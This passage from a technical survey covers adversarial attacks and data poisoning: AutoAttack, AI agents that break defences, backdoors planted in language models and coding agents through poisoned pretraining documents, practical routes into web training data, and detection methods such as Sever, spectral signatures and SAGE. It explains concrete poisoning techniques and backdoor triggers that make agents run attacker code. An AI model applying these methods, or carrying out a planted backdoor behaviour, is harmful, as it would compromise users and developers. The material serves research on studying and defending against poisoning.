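$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\, D(x+\delta),$$

where $t$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants and $\lambda$ sets how much weight evasion gets. The detector makes the search harder, since one perturbation has to fool two models, but it may not make it impossible.

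Lin and colleagues found a related weakness in SSNI, a purifier that estimates from each input how much noise to add. On photographs with smooth, visible perturbations, its estimate rose by only about 1%, because the perturbations looked like ordinary image content. SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy against attackers who didn't know about it, while purifying with a fixed noise level that gave the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%.

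### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and the results are hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack in 2020 from four attacks that need no tuning:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR uses the same search with a loss based on ratios of differences between raw scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so extreme confidence can't flatten it.
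- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary.
- Square Attack is the random search described earlier, which uses no gradients and can therefore expose some cases of masking.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *Auto-ART* reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

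RobustBench ranks models with AutoAttack and accepts only those that such a fixed test can evaluate reasonably well. A model can't have gradients that are zero almost everywhere, give different outputs for the same image, or run an optimization loop while classifying. The second rule excludes randomized purifiers such as DiffPure, which AutoAttack evaluates poorly anyway. The rules still allow some gradient masking. MeanSparse, for example, was accepted because its filter flattens the gradient only near the average feature values.

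### Beyond one budget and one norm

A leaderboard score gives a model's accuracy at a single perturbation budget. A model that leads at 8/255 may trail at 12/255 because its accuracy falls faster as the budget grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole curve of accuracy against budget with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful change to each image. This avoids running a new attack for each budget. If the smallest changes found for four images are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255, accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4/255 and 50% at 8/255.

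Scionis and colleagues build ensembles of attacks by repeatedly adding, from a large pool, the attack that gives the most improvement per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They tested the ensembles on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. For L2 perturbations, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For L-infinity perturbations, they matched or beat it on 10 of the 13.

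When Scionis and colleagues varied the perturbation budget under L2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the rankings. They propose ranking defences by the gap between each one's accuracy and the best accuracy of any tested defence at the same budget, summed over all budgets. This avoids choosing a single budget, but it gives credit for robustness at budgets that may not matter to a particular user. The ensembles' success is also measured only against the best result in their own pool.

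The choice of norm can matter even more. In results reprinted by Nie and colleagues, a network trained against L-infinity perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy against those at 8/255, but only 19.2% against L2 perturbations of size 1 and 4.8% against small spatial distortions. *Auto-ART* reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several norms. It also cites a test of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. Defenders can rarely choose which norm an attacker uses, so the worst case is usually the more relevant figure.

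### AI agents that break defences

Much of the work in an adaptive attack is programming, so it suits AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent the code of a defence and 1,000 images, which the agent must perturb within a standard budget, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on the perturbed images falls below half the accuracy on the clean ones. Of the 75 defences, 51 come from real research code and 24 are published defences that were rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse.

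In the version of their paper presented at the ICML conference in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defences but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 broke slightly more of the exercise-style defences than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 (79% against 75%), but more than twice as many of the real ones (30% against 13%).

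The preprint from March 2025 shows where an earlier agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed. It ran 31 of the 51 real defences in the required form and computed gradients through 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and PGD on 11. When a defence had masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents called functions that version didn't have. The gap between their results on exercises and on real code is therefore partly due to untidy or outdated software, and is little evidence of how robust the real defences are.

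A perfect score may also be impossible. To break the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, an agent would have to push its accuracy below 46.84%, and no known attack comes close. But the benchmark includes only a few adversarially trained networks, so these networks can't account for most of the failures.

These results are from mid-2025, and current agents would probably do much better. The benchmark's public attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a related task, *Claudini* (2026) had AI agents repeatedly propose, program and test attacks on language models. The agents' algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones, but the agents did significantly worse without access to the code of those earlier attacks.

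## How poisoned training data changes a model

An attacker who poisons training data has to supply the examples before the model exists. The learner will mix them with many others, and the attacker usually can't change them once training has started.

### Three aims

Some attackers want to lower a model's accuracy on everything. A spammer might send a filter so many misleading messages that its users switch it off. Such an attack usually takes a lot of poisoned data because the clean examples contradict it. If 1% of the cats in a training set are labelled "dog", the network can still learn what cats look like from the other 99%.

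A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen input, such as a photograph of a particular person. It can work with far fewer examples and hardly changes the model's accuracy on a test set.

A backdoor makes the model produce the attacker's chosen output whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a certain sticker or phrase. The attacker can add the trigger to any number of inputs, including ones created after training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a conditional instruction the model has learned. Attackers can pursue similar aims by poisoning the documents a search engine ranks or the rewards a reinforcement-learning agent receives.

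### The two-level problem

Write $A(\theta)$ for the attacker's own loss, which is low when a model with weights $\theta$ does what the attacker wants. For a targeted attack on an input $x_t$, this could be the cross-entropy for the wrong label that the attacker has chosen. For a backdoor, it could be the average of that loss over inputs with the trigger, plus the ordinary loss on clean inputs so that the model still seems normal. The attacker picks the poisoned examples $D_p$, and the learner trains on them together with the clean data $D$:

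$$\min_{D_p} A(\theta^*), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup D_p} L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big).$$

Choosing poisoned training examples is a nested optimization problem, because the attacker can evaluate a set of them only by working out what model the learner would train on it.

For a simple enough learner, the attacker can work out by hand how a poisoned example changes the model and which example does the most damage. In Schmidt and colleagues' linear classifier, the weights are an average of the $n$ training examples. One extra example $x_p$ with label $y_p = \pm 1$ adds about $y_p\,(x_p \cdot x_t)/n$ to the score of $x_t$, so doubling the training set halves the effect. The example of a given L2 size that pushes the score furthest towards the wrong class is a copy of $x_t$, scaled to that size, with the opposite label.

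A deep network has no such formula for its final weights. In principle, calculus still gives the effect of slightly changing a poisoned example:

$$\frac{dA}{dx_p} = -\,(\nabla_\theta A)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_p), y_p\big),$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss. It has a row and a column for every weight. For a network with 10 million weights, that makes $10^{14}$ entries, or about 400 terabytes at four bytes each.

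Approximations avoid writing out the matrix, but the formula also assumes that training ends at a single, well-defined minimum. Deep networks have many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The attacker could instead differentiate through every step of a training run, but that takes a lot of memory, and they would have to repeat the run each time they changed the poisoned examples. Their run may also differ from the victim's.

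Practical attacks on deep networks therefore rely on shortcuts that push the weights in roughly the right direction.

### How a network learns a backdoor

The simplest way to poison training data is to add examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. BadNets, an attack from 2017, adds a fixed trigger to some training images and changes their labels to the target class (Liang, Jing and colleagues, *BadCLIP++*, 2026).

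Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, specify a backdoor by a trigger map $\tau$, which inserts the trigger into an input, a payload map $\pi$, which replaces the correct output with the attacker's, and a poison rate $\rho$. The attacker picks a subset $S$ containing a share $\rho$ of the clean data and adds

$$D_p = \{(\tau(x), \pi(y)) : (x,y) \in S\}.$$

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a poison rate of 1% means adding 500 altered copies. For BadNets, $\tau$ could paste a yellow square into a corner and $\pi$ could change each copy's label to "dog".

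The linear cat classifier described earlier helps explain why a small number of poisoned examples can be enough. We can give it one more input, equal to 1 if the yellow square is present and 0 if not, with its own weight $v$. This weight has no effect on the score of an image without the square. The gradient of the loss with respect to $v$ is proportional to the input, so clean images never change $v$, however many there are. Each poisoned cat, labelled "dog", lowers $v$ slightly. If $v$ falls by 0.005 each time, just over 100 poisoned examples bring it below −0.5, which is enough to make the classifier label a cat with a score of +0.5 as "dog" when the square is present.

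Training on the poisoned cats also shifts the other weights towards "dog", but the far more numerous correctly labelled cats shift them back. Only the yellow square reliably separates the cats labelled "dog" from the other cats, so its weight ends up accounting for the difference in labels.

A real network has to detect the trigger with the same weights it uses for clean images, so clean examples can interfere with the backdoor and later training can weaken it.

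Syros and colleagues measure a backdoor by its attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and its false-trigger rate, the share of clean inputs that activate it. An ordinary accuracy test reveals neither a high success rate nor a low false-trigger rate, because the test set almost never contains the trigger.

### Correct labels and matched gradients

Someone looking through the data might notice a cat labelled "dog", so clean-label poisoning keeps a correct-looking label on every altered example.

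Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a bird, $x_t$, as "dog". They take $P$ photographs of dogs, leave the labels alone, and add a faint perturbation $\delta_i$ to each. In gradient matching, they choose the perturbations so that learning to recognize these dogs also moves the weights towards calling the bird a dog:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; 1 - \cos\Big( \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_t), \text{dog}\big),\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), \text{dog}\big) \Big).$$

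The first gradient describes the weight change the attacker wants, and the second, $g$, describes the change the poisoned dog images will produce. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If the learner takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g$, the attacker's loss $A$ changes by about $-\eta\, g \cdot \nabla_\theta A$. This loss therefore falls whenever the cosine is positive, even though the learner is only fitting correctly labelled images of dogs.

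This method replaces the whole inner problem with gradients at one set of weights, normally those of a network the attacker has already trained on clean data. The attack relies on the two gradients staying roughly aligned in the victim's network, which starts from different random weights and changes throughout training. The clean examples also contribute gradients, which may push the weights the other way. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and was the first to cause targeted misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset.

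### 250 documents

Large language models are a tempting target because much of their training data comes from the public web. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. This made larger models seem safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text.

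In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. For each of the eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

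The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The trigger was the word "SUDO", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of normal text, the trigger, and several hundred randomly chosen tokens.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

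Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest's. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length to control 0.1% of the largest model's data. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

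"Near-constant" is fair but imprecise. Since 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, the minimum needed could have more than doubled between the smallest model and the largest without changing the final results. The similar timing during training makes a large increase less likely. Even a doubling would be slow growth, because the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest under the standard rule.

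The linear example suggests that one reason clean text dilutes the attack so little is that training on text without the trigger does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means. Souly and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

They found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, which would make 100 examples in one batch less effective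 than the same examples spread over many batches.

The success of attacks on fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a pretrained model to a purpose, also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned ones. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

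### What further clean training does

A backdoor may weaken if the model is trained further on clean text. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia models that switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared, using only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in, but the pattern was not simple. One model's backdoor weakened faster than another's at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

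This experiment used the language-switching backdoor and continued the same kind of training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, which teaches commercial models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2024 pretraining experiment, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, suggested that gibberish backdoors could survive post-training. The same year, Anthropic researchers found that safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, especially larger ones, but they had inserted those backdoors after pretraining.

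### From gibberish to harmful actions

Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, because the model doesn't have to understand a request, choose a suitable moment or get any details right. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours, such as an AI agent performing malicious actions in particular circumstances, may need more data.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

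They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, with 0.1% of the data poisoned:

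| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but the success rate per attempt is lower. A score of 92.7% on this measure could in principle correspond to a per-attempt rate anywhere from about 3% to 93%. On versions of the tasks without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of agents trained on unpoisoned data.

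Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, worked far better than imitation conversations that demonstrated it. For the 4-billion-weight model and the file-path trigger, the imitation conversations achieved only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learned pattern of conversation more easily than a learned belief.

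The attack became much weaker with less poison. In a single training run of the largest model with the rare string, 0.1% poisoning gave a success rate of 20.0%. The rate was 0.8% at 0.01% poisoning and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise to noise. Those 2,500 documents rarely produced the harmful action, although a tenth as many had reliably produced gibberish in a model three times the size.

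That is a reason not to apply the figure of 250 to complex behaviours, but it does not refute the near-constant result. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text in every run, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. They also measured the backdoor after post-training. They tried the lower poisoning rates only with the weaker trigger, and the file-path trigger might do much better at those rates. Success rose with model size, which is worrying for larger models, but 4 billion weights is small by current standards.

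An attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process and then publishes the model can do more. Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and tested them in three programs for running coding agents. The attack success rate reached 96.2%, though this is weak evidence of what someone who can only post text on the web could achieve. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made the models worse at ordinary coding, but a short period of reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss without removing the backdoor. Some of the finished models scored higher than the clean ones, which would give users a reason to choose them.

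### Ways into a training set

Few outsiders can edit a company's training data directly, but many can change the websites the company collects it from. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. Some large image datasets are distributed as lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired web address on the list and replace the pictures there. Other datasets use copies of Wikipedia made at predictable times, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before a copy is made and get it into the dataset even if the edit is soon reversed.

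According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the Wikipedia estimate, an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. That share is more than a thousand times larger than the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's data. It is an upper estimate of what an attacker could insert, and the developer's filters might remove some of it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines. These studies show that an attacker could poison pretraining data this way, but not that anyone has damaged a deployed model by doing so.

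Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, openly tries to poison the data used to train AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the project gives website owners links to poisoned data, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The data is mostly computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The organizers, some of whom reportedly work for major US AI companies, regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it.

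Despite the headline, Landymore describes no model that the campaign had harmed, and notes that companies might easily filter the data out. The near-constant result also supports the campaign less than it might seem to, because Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, without a trigger. The effect of its faulty code therefore depends on how much working code is also in the training set.

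Attackers could also poison fine-tuning data. Companies often buy it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues say there is less research on how practical this is. Developers also download datasets and ready-made models that strangers have published. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 12 November 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, warns that poisoned datasets and models can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. The report's summary describes this as a possible attack and mentions no victims. Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, where the attacks were laboratory experiments.

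## Finding and removing poisoned examples

A learner who can't keep poisoned examples out of a training set can try to find them afterwards. Many methods for this build on robust mean estimation, the problem of estimating a dataset's average after an attacker has replaced part of the data.

### A shifted mean raises the variance

Suppose clean points have variance 1 in every direction, and an attacker moves 5% of them by 10 units in the same direction. The mean moves by 0.5, but the points also become more spread out along that direction. If the attacker moves a share $\epsilon$ of the points by a distance $\Delta$, then

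$$\text{shift in the mean} = \epsilon\Delta, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2 + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\Delta^2.$$

Here the variance rises to $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 5.75$. An attacker who wants to keep it below 2 can move the points by only 4.6 units, which shifts the mean by 0.23. In general, an attacker can hide a shift of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$, however many dimensions the data has.

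Measuring each point's distance from the mean wouldn't reveal this attack in high dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, a clean point typically lies about 100 units from the mean and a poisoned one about 100.5, a difference smaller than the normal variation among clean points. A robust estimator instead finds the direction in which the data varies most, called the top singular vector, and scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction. In the example, clean points score 1.25 on average and poisoned ones about 91. The estimator removes the highest-scoring points and repeats the process until no direction has too much variance.

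Most such methods must be given an upper limit on the share of corrupted data. Setting it too low can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong, and setting it too high makes the estimate less accurate. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) run the estimator with many limits and pick the lowest one whose estimate is consistent with those from all the higher limits. The error is at most about three times what it would be if the true share were known.

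This doesn't work if the variance of the clean data is also unknown. Suppose 90 values are 0 and ten are 21. The 21s could be fake, which would make the true mean 0, or all the values could be genuine, which would make it 2.1, and we can't tell which from the data alone.

### Sever: the same test on gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, apply the variance test to a model's gradients:

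1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the learned weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared component in that direction.
4. Remove the highest scorers, retrain, and repeat.

Training settles where the gradients average to about zero. If 5% of the examples are poisoned and keep the weights away from where the clean examples alone would take them, their average gradient must be 19 times as large as that of the clean examples and point the opposite way. Poisoned examples that do serious damage should therefore stand out by their large gradients.

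Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, if the clean gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, Sever very probably ends at weights where the true average gradient is at most on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The bound doesn't grow with the number of weights. If the loss is convex, the model is therefore close to the best one, but for a deep network the bound guarantees only a nearly flat point on the loss surface, where the model could still be poor.

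In a test on a linear spam filter trained on 4,137 emails, Sever limited the error to 7.34% under the worst attack tried with 1% poisoned data, compared with 3% without poisoning. With simpler defences, such as removing the examples with the highest loss, the worst-case error was 13.43% to 20.48%. In a separate test on drug data, most of the simpler defences did worse than no defence because they mainly removed good examples.

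When 3% of the training emails were poisoned, the worst error of a spam filter trained with Sever was 13.53%. The filter had classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever did not remove them. They began to do damage only after Sever had removed other poisoned emails. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six attacks that had caused this problem. Sever can also miss poisoned examples when the clean gradients already vary greatly in a few directions.

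Backdoors are harder to detect with this approach. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tested related robust-training methods on backdoored image data, and they did not reliably identify the poisoned images. This is probably because a deep network can fit the poisoned images as well as the clean ones, which leaves the gradients for both close to zero.

### Spectral signatures: the same test on features

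Tran and colleagues had more success with a network's internal features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image. They trained a network on the suspect data, took the features of all images with a given label, and scored each image along the direction in which those features varied most. They then removed the highest-scoring images from every class and trained a new network.

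Their attacks on CIFAR-10, like BadNets, used a small mark as the trigger, sometimes a single pixel. The mark was too faint for the test to work on raw pixels, but the network learns to amplify it because it determines the label. When they added marked cars to the cat class, the largest singular value of the features, which measures the spread in the top direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The method often removed every poisoned image, and the retrained network's misclassification rate on marked images was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

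Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate if the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\epsilon$, though they did not try to find the best constant. For 5% poison and a variance of 1, the guarantee requires the means to be at least 10.95 apart. The earlier example falls just short of this, even though its scores are far apart.

The defender also has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a maximum of 250, it discards 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If all 250 poisoned images are in one class, at least 3,500 of the discarded images are clean.

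*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses spectral signatures, on the grounds that a shared trigger makes the features of poisoned examples resemble one another. But an attacker can avoid this pattern. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack that keeps the trigger secret until after training. Against this attack, the spectral method flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, yet for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images, while picking 135 at random would have caught about 15. The features of the poisoned images were hardly separate from those of the clean ones, so there was no unusual direction to find.

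### Defences during and after training

Anti-backdoor learning, introduced in 2021, tracks the loss of each example during training. Because a trigger always goes with the same label, the network may learn it sooner than it learns to recognize cats or dogs. The defence therefore flags the examples with the lowest loss, and the defender can then exclude them or make the network unlearn them. It can also flag clean examples that are easy to learn, and it may miss a clean-label attack that the network doesn't learn quickly.

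Someone who downloads a finished model can't filter its training data. Fine-pruning, from 2018, instead runs clean images through the network and removes neurons that stay inactive, on the theory that they respond only to the trigger. It then fine-tunes what remains on clean data. Both steps require a reference set, a small set of training examples that the user has checked and trusts.

Pruning works only if its rule selects the neurons that the backdoor uses. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared pruning methods using a clean reference set equal to 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning reduced the success rate of three attacks to below 1% but left BadNets at 100%. Another method, which removes neurons sensitive to adversarial noise, reduced BadNets to 2.67% but left a different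 attack at 100%.

Trigger reconstruction searches for the backdoor's input pattern instead. For each class $k$, Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for a small patch that makes clean images count as members of that class. With a mask $m$ for the patch's position and a pattern $\Delta$ for its colours, it searches for low values of

$$L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\,k\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1.$$

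The second term penalizes large patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. The defender can then fine-tune the network to give the correct label when the patch is present. The method works better against a sticker than against a trigger that slightly warps the whole image.

Iwahana and colleagues avoid having to guess what the trigger looks like. They search the last layer of features for the smallest shift $s_k$ that moves every clean image into class $k$:

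$$\min_{s_k} \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(s_k+h_i)\ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and } j\ne k,$$

where $h_i$ contains the features of image $i$ and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. An unusually small shift suggests a backdoor, and fine-tuning then teaches the network to keep the correct label despite the shift. Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.71% to 2.43%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 92.24%. An existing fine-tuning method, FT-SAM, did slightly better on both measures there, with 2.02% and 92.86%. On traffic signs, however, FT-SAM left an average success rate of 34.09%, compared with 2.39% for the new method.

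The new method needs a separate threshold for each dataset. Iwahana and colleagues flagged a class on CIFAR-10 if its shift was more than 2 standard deviations below the average, but used a threshold of 3.5 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The smallest shift in a clean Tiny ImageNet model was 2.45 standard deviations below the average, so the CIFAR-10 threshold would have produced a false positive.

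### Filtering image-text data for CLIP

CLIP's training images come with captions instead of labels, so there are no fixed classes to examine one at a time. Poisoning 0.01% of the data can also be enough to plant a backdoor. If an attacker moves 0.01% of the points by 10 units, the variance rises only from 1 to 1.01, which a variance test could easily miss.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, therefore looked at each example's nearest neighbours. In CLIP's features, images with the trigger form a tight group far from everything else. But in a random batch of 1,024 examples, a poisoned image has a 90% chance of being the only one, so its nearest neighbours are distant clean images. One of their scores compares an example $q$ with its $k$ nearest neighbours:

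$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of neighbours and $d_k$ is the distance from an example to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for the suspect image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2.

The tests covered ten attacks on about 2.3 million image-caption pairs from CC3M, a collection taken from the web. With a ResNet-50 image network, the neighbour test had at least a 97% chance of scoring a poisoned example higher than a clean one. For a simple patch trigger, the chance was 99.86%, compared with 27.86% for anti-backdoor learning, which is worse than guessing. CLIP's loss for one example depends on which others are in the batch, so a low loss is a less reliable sign of poison. The neighbour test was weaker with a vision transformer, scoring 71.48% on a clean-label attack, though that attack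 succeeded only 19% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and retrained the ResNet-50 model. Attack success fell below 1% for most triggers, with little change in clean accuracy. For the patch trigger, removing 1% was enough. This discards about 23,000 pairs to catch about 230 poisoned ones, but web data contains many useless pairs, such as those whose image is just a notice that the original is no longer available. Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four A100 processors. However, the defender must first train a model on the suspect data, which takes about 100 processor-hours, and then train again on the filtered data.

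The filter also turned up 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption. Huang and colleagues suspected that these had accidentally created a backdoor. Using trigger reconstruction, they recovered cake-like patterns from their own model and from a public one trained on a larger related dataset. When added to other photographs, the patterns made the two models give the associated answer 92.38% and 98.92% of the time. The patterns' resemblance to a birthday cake is better evidence of a backdoor than these success rates, since an optimized patch can also fool a clean model.

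### SAGE: starting from known poison

Most defences that use a reference set assume that every example in it is clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, include confirmed poison as well. Their default set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, turns each image into features. SAGE then lets the verified images vote on every other training image $i$, with more weight for similar ones:

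$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the features, and $\tau$ controls how much more weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. For example, if $\tau$ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones, the result is 0.95.

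Han and colleagues tested the defence SAGE against three targeted clean-label attacks, including gradient matching, with 500 poisoned images in each training set. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of these and removed 769 to 995 images in total. No attack succeeded in more than one of 20 trials, though even zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. In one gradient-matching test, the attack success rate was 5% with either SAGE or another defence, EPIC, but EPIC removed 20,174 images and SAGE removed 897.

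Networks trained from scratch after SAGE's filtering were about five percentage points less accurate than undefended ones. The gap may come from a difference in training procedure rather than from the filtering, since accuracy fell about as much with another defence that removed fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images.

SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoors, reducing their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13.1% and 46.2%. A defence called FLARE lowered the rates to between 4.5% and 10.2%, but accuracy on clean data fell to between 46% and 55%.

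Building the verified set takes more work than the figure of 22 images suggests. When 1% of the data is poisoned, as in these tests, an inspector who never missed a poisoned image would have to check about 200 random images to find two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. At that rate, the inspector would have to check about 1,400. An investigation of an earlier attack might supply poisoned examples with less work.

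SAGE also depends on the verified poisoned images resembling the other poisoned images. An attacker could make them more varied, though this might weaken the attack. Han and colleagues did not test this, or what happens when a poisoned image is mistakenly verified as clean. In earlier work that they cite, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made another detector perform worse than random.

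### A review of 183 defence papers

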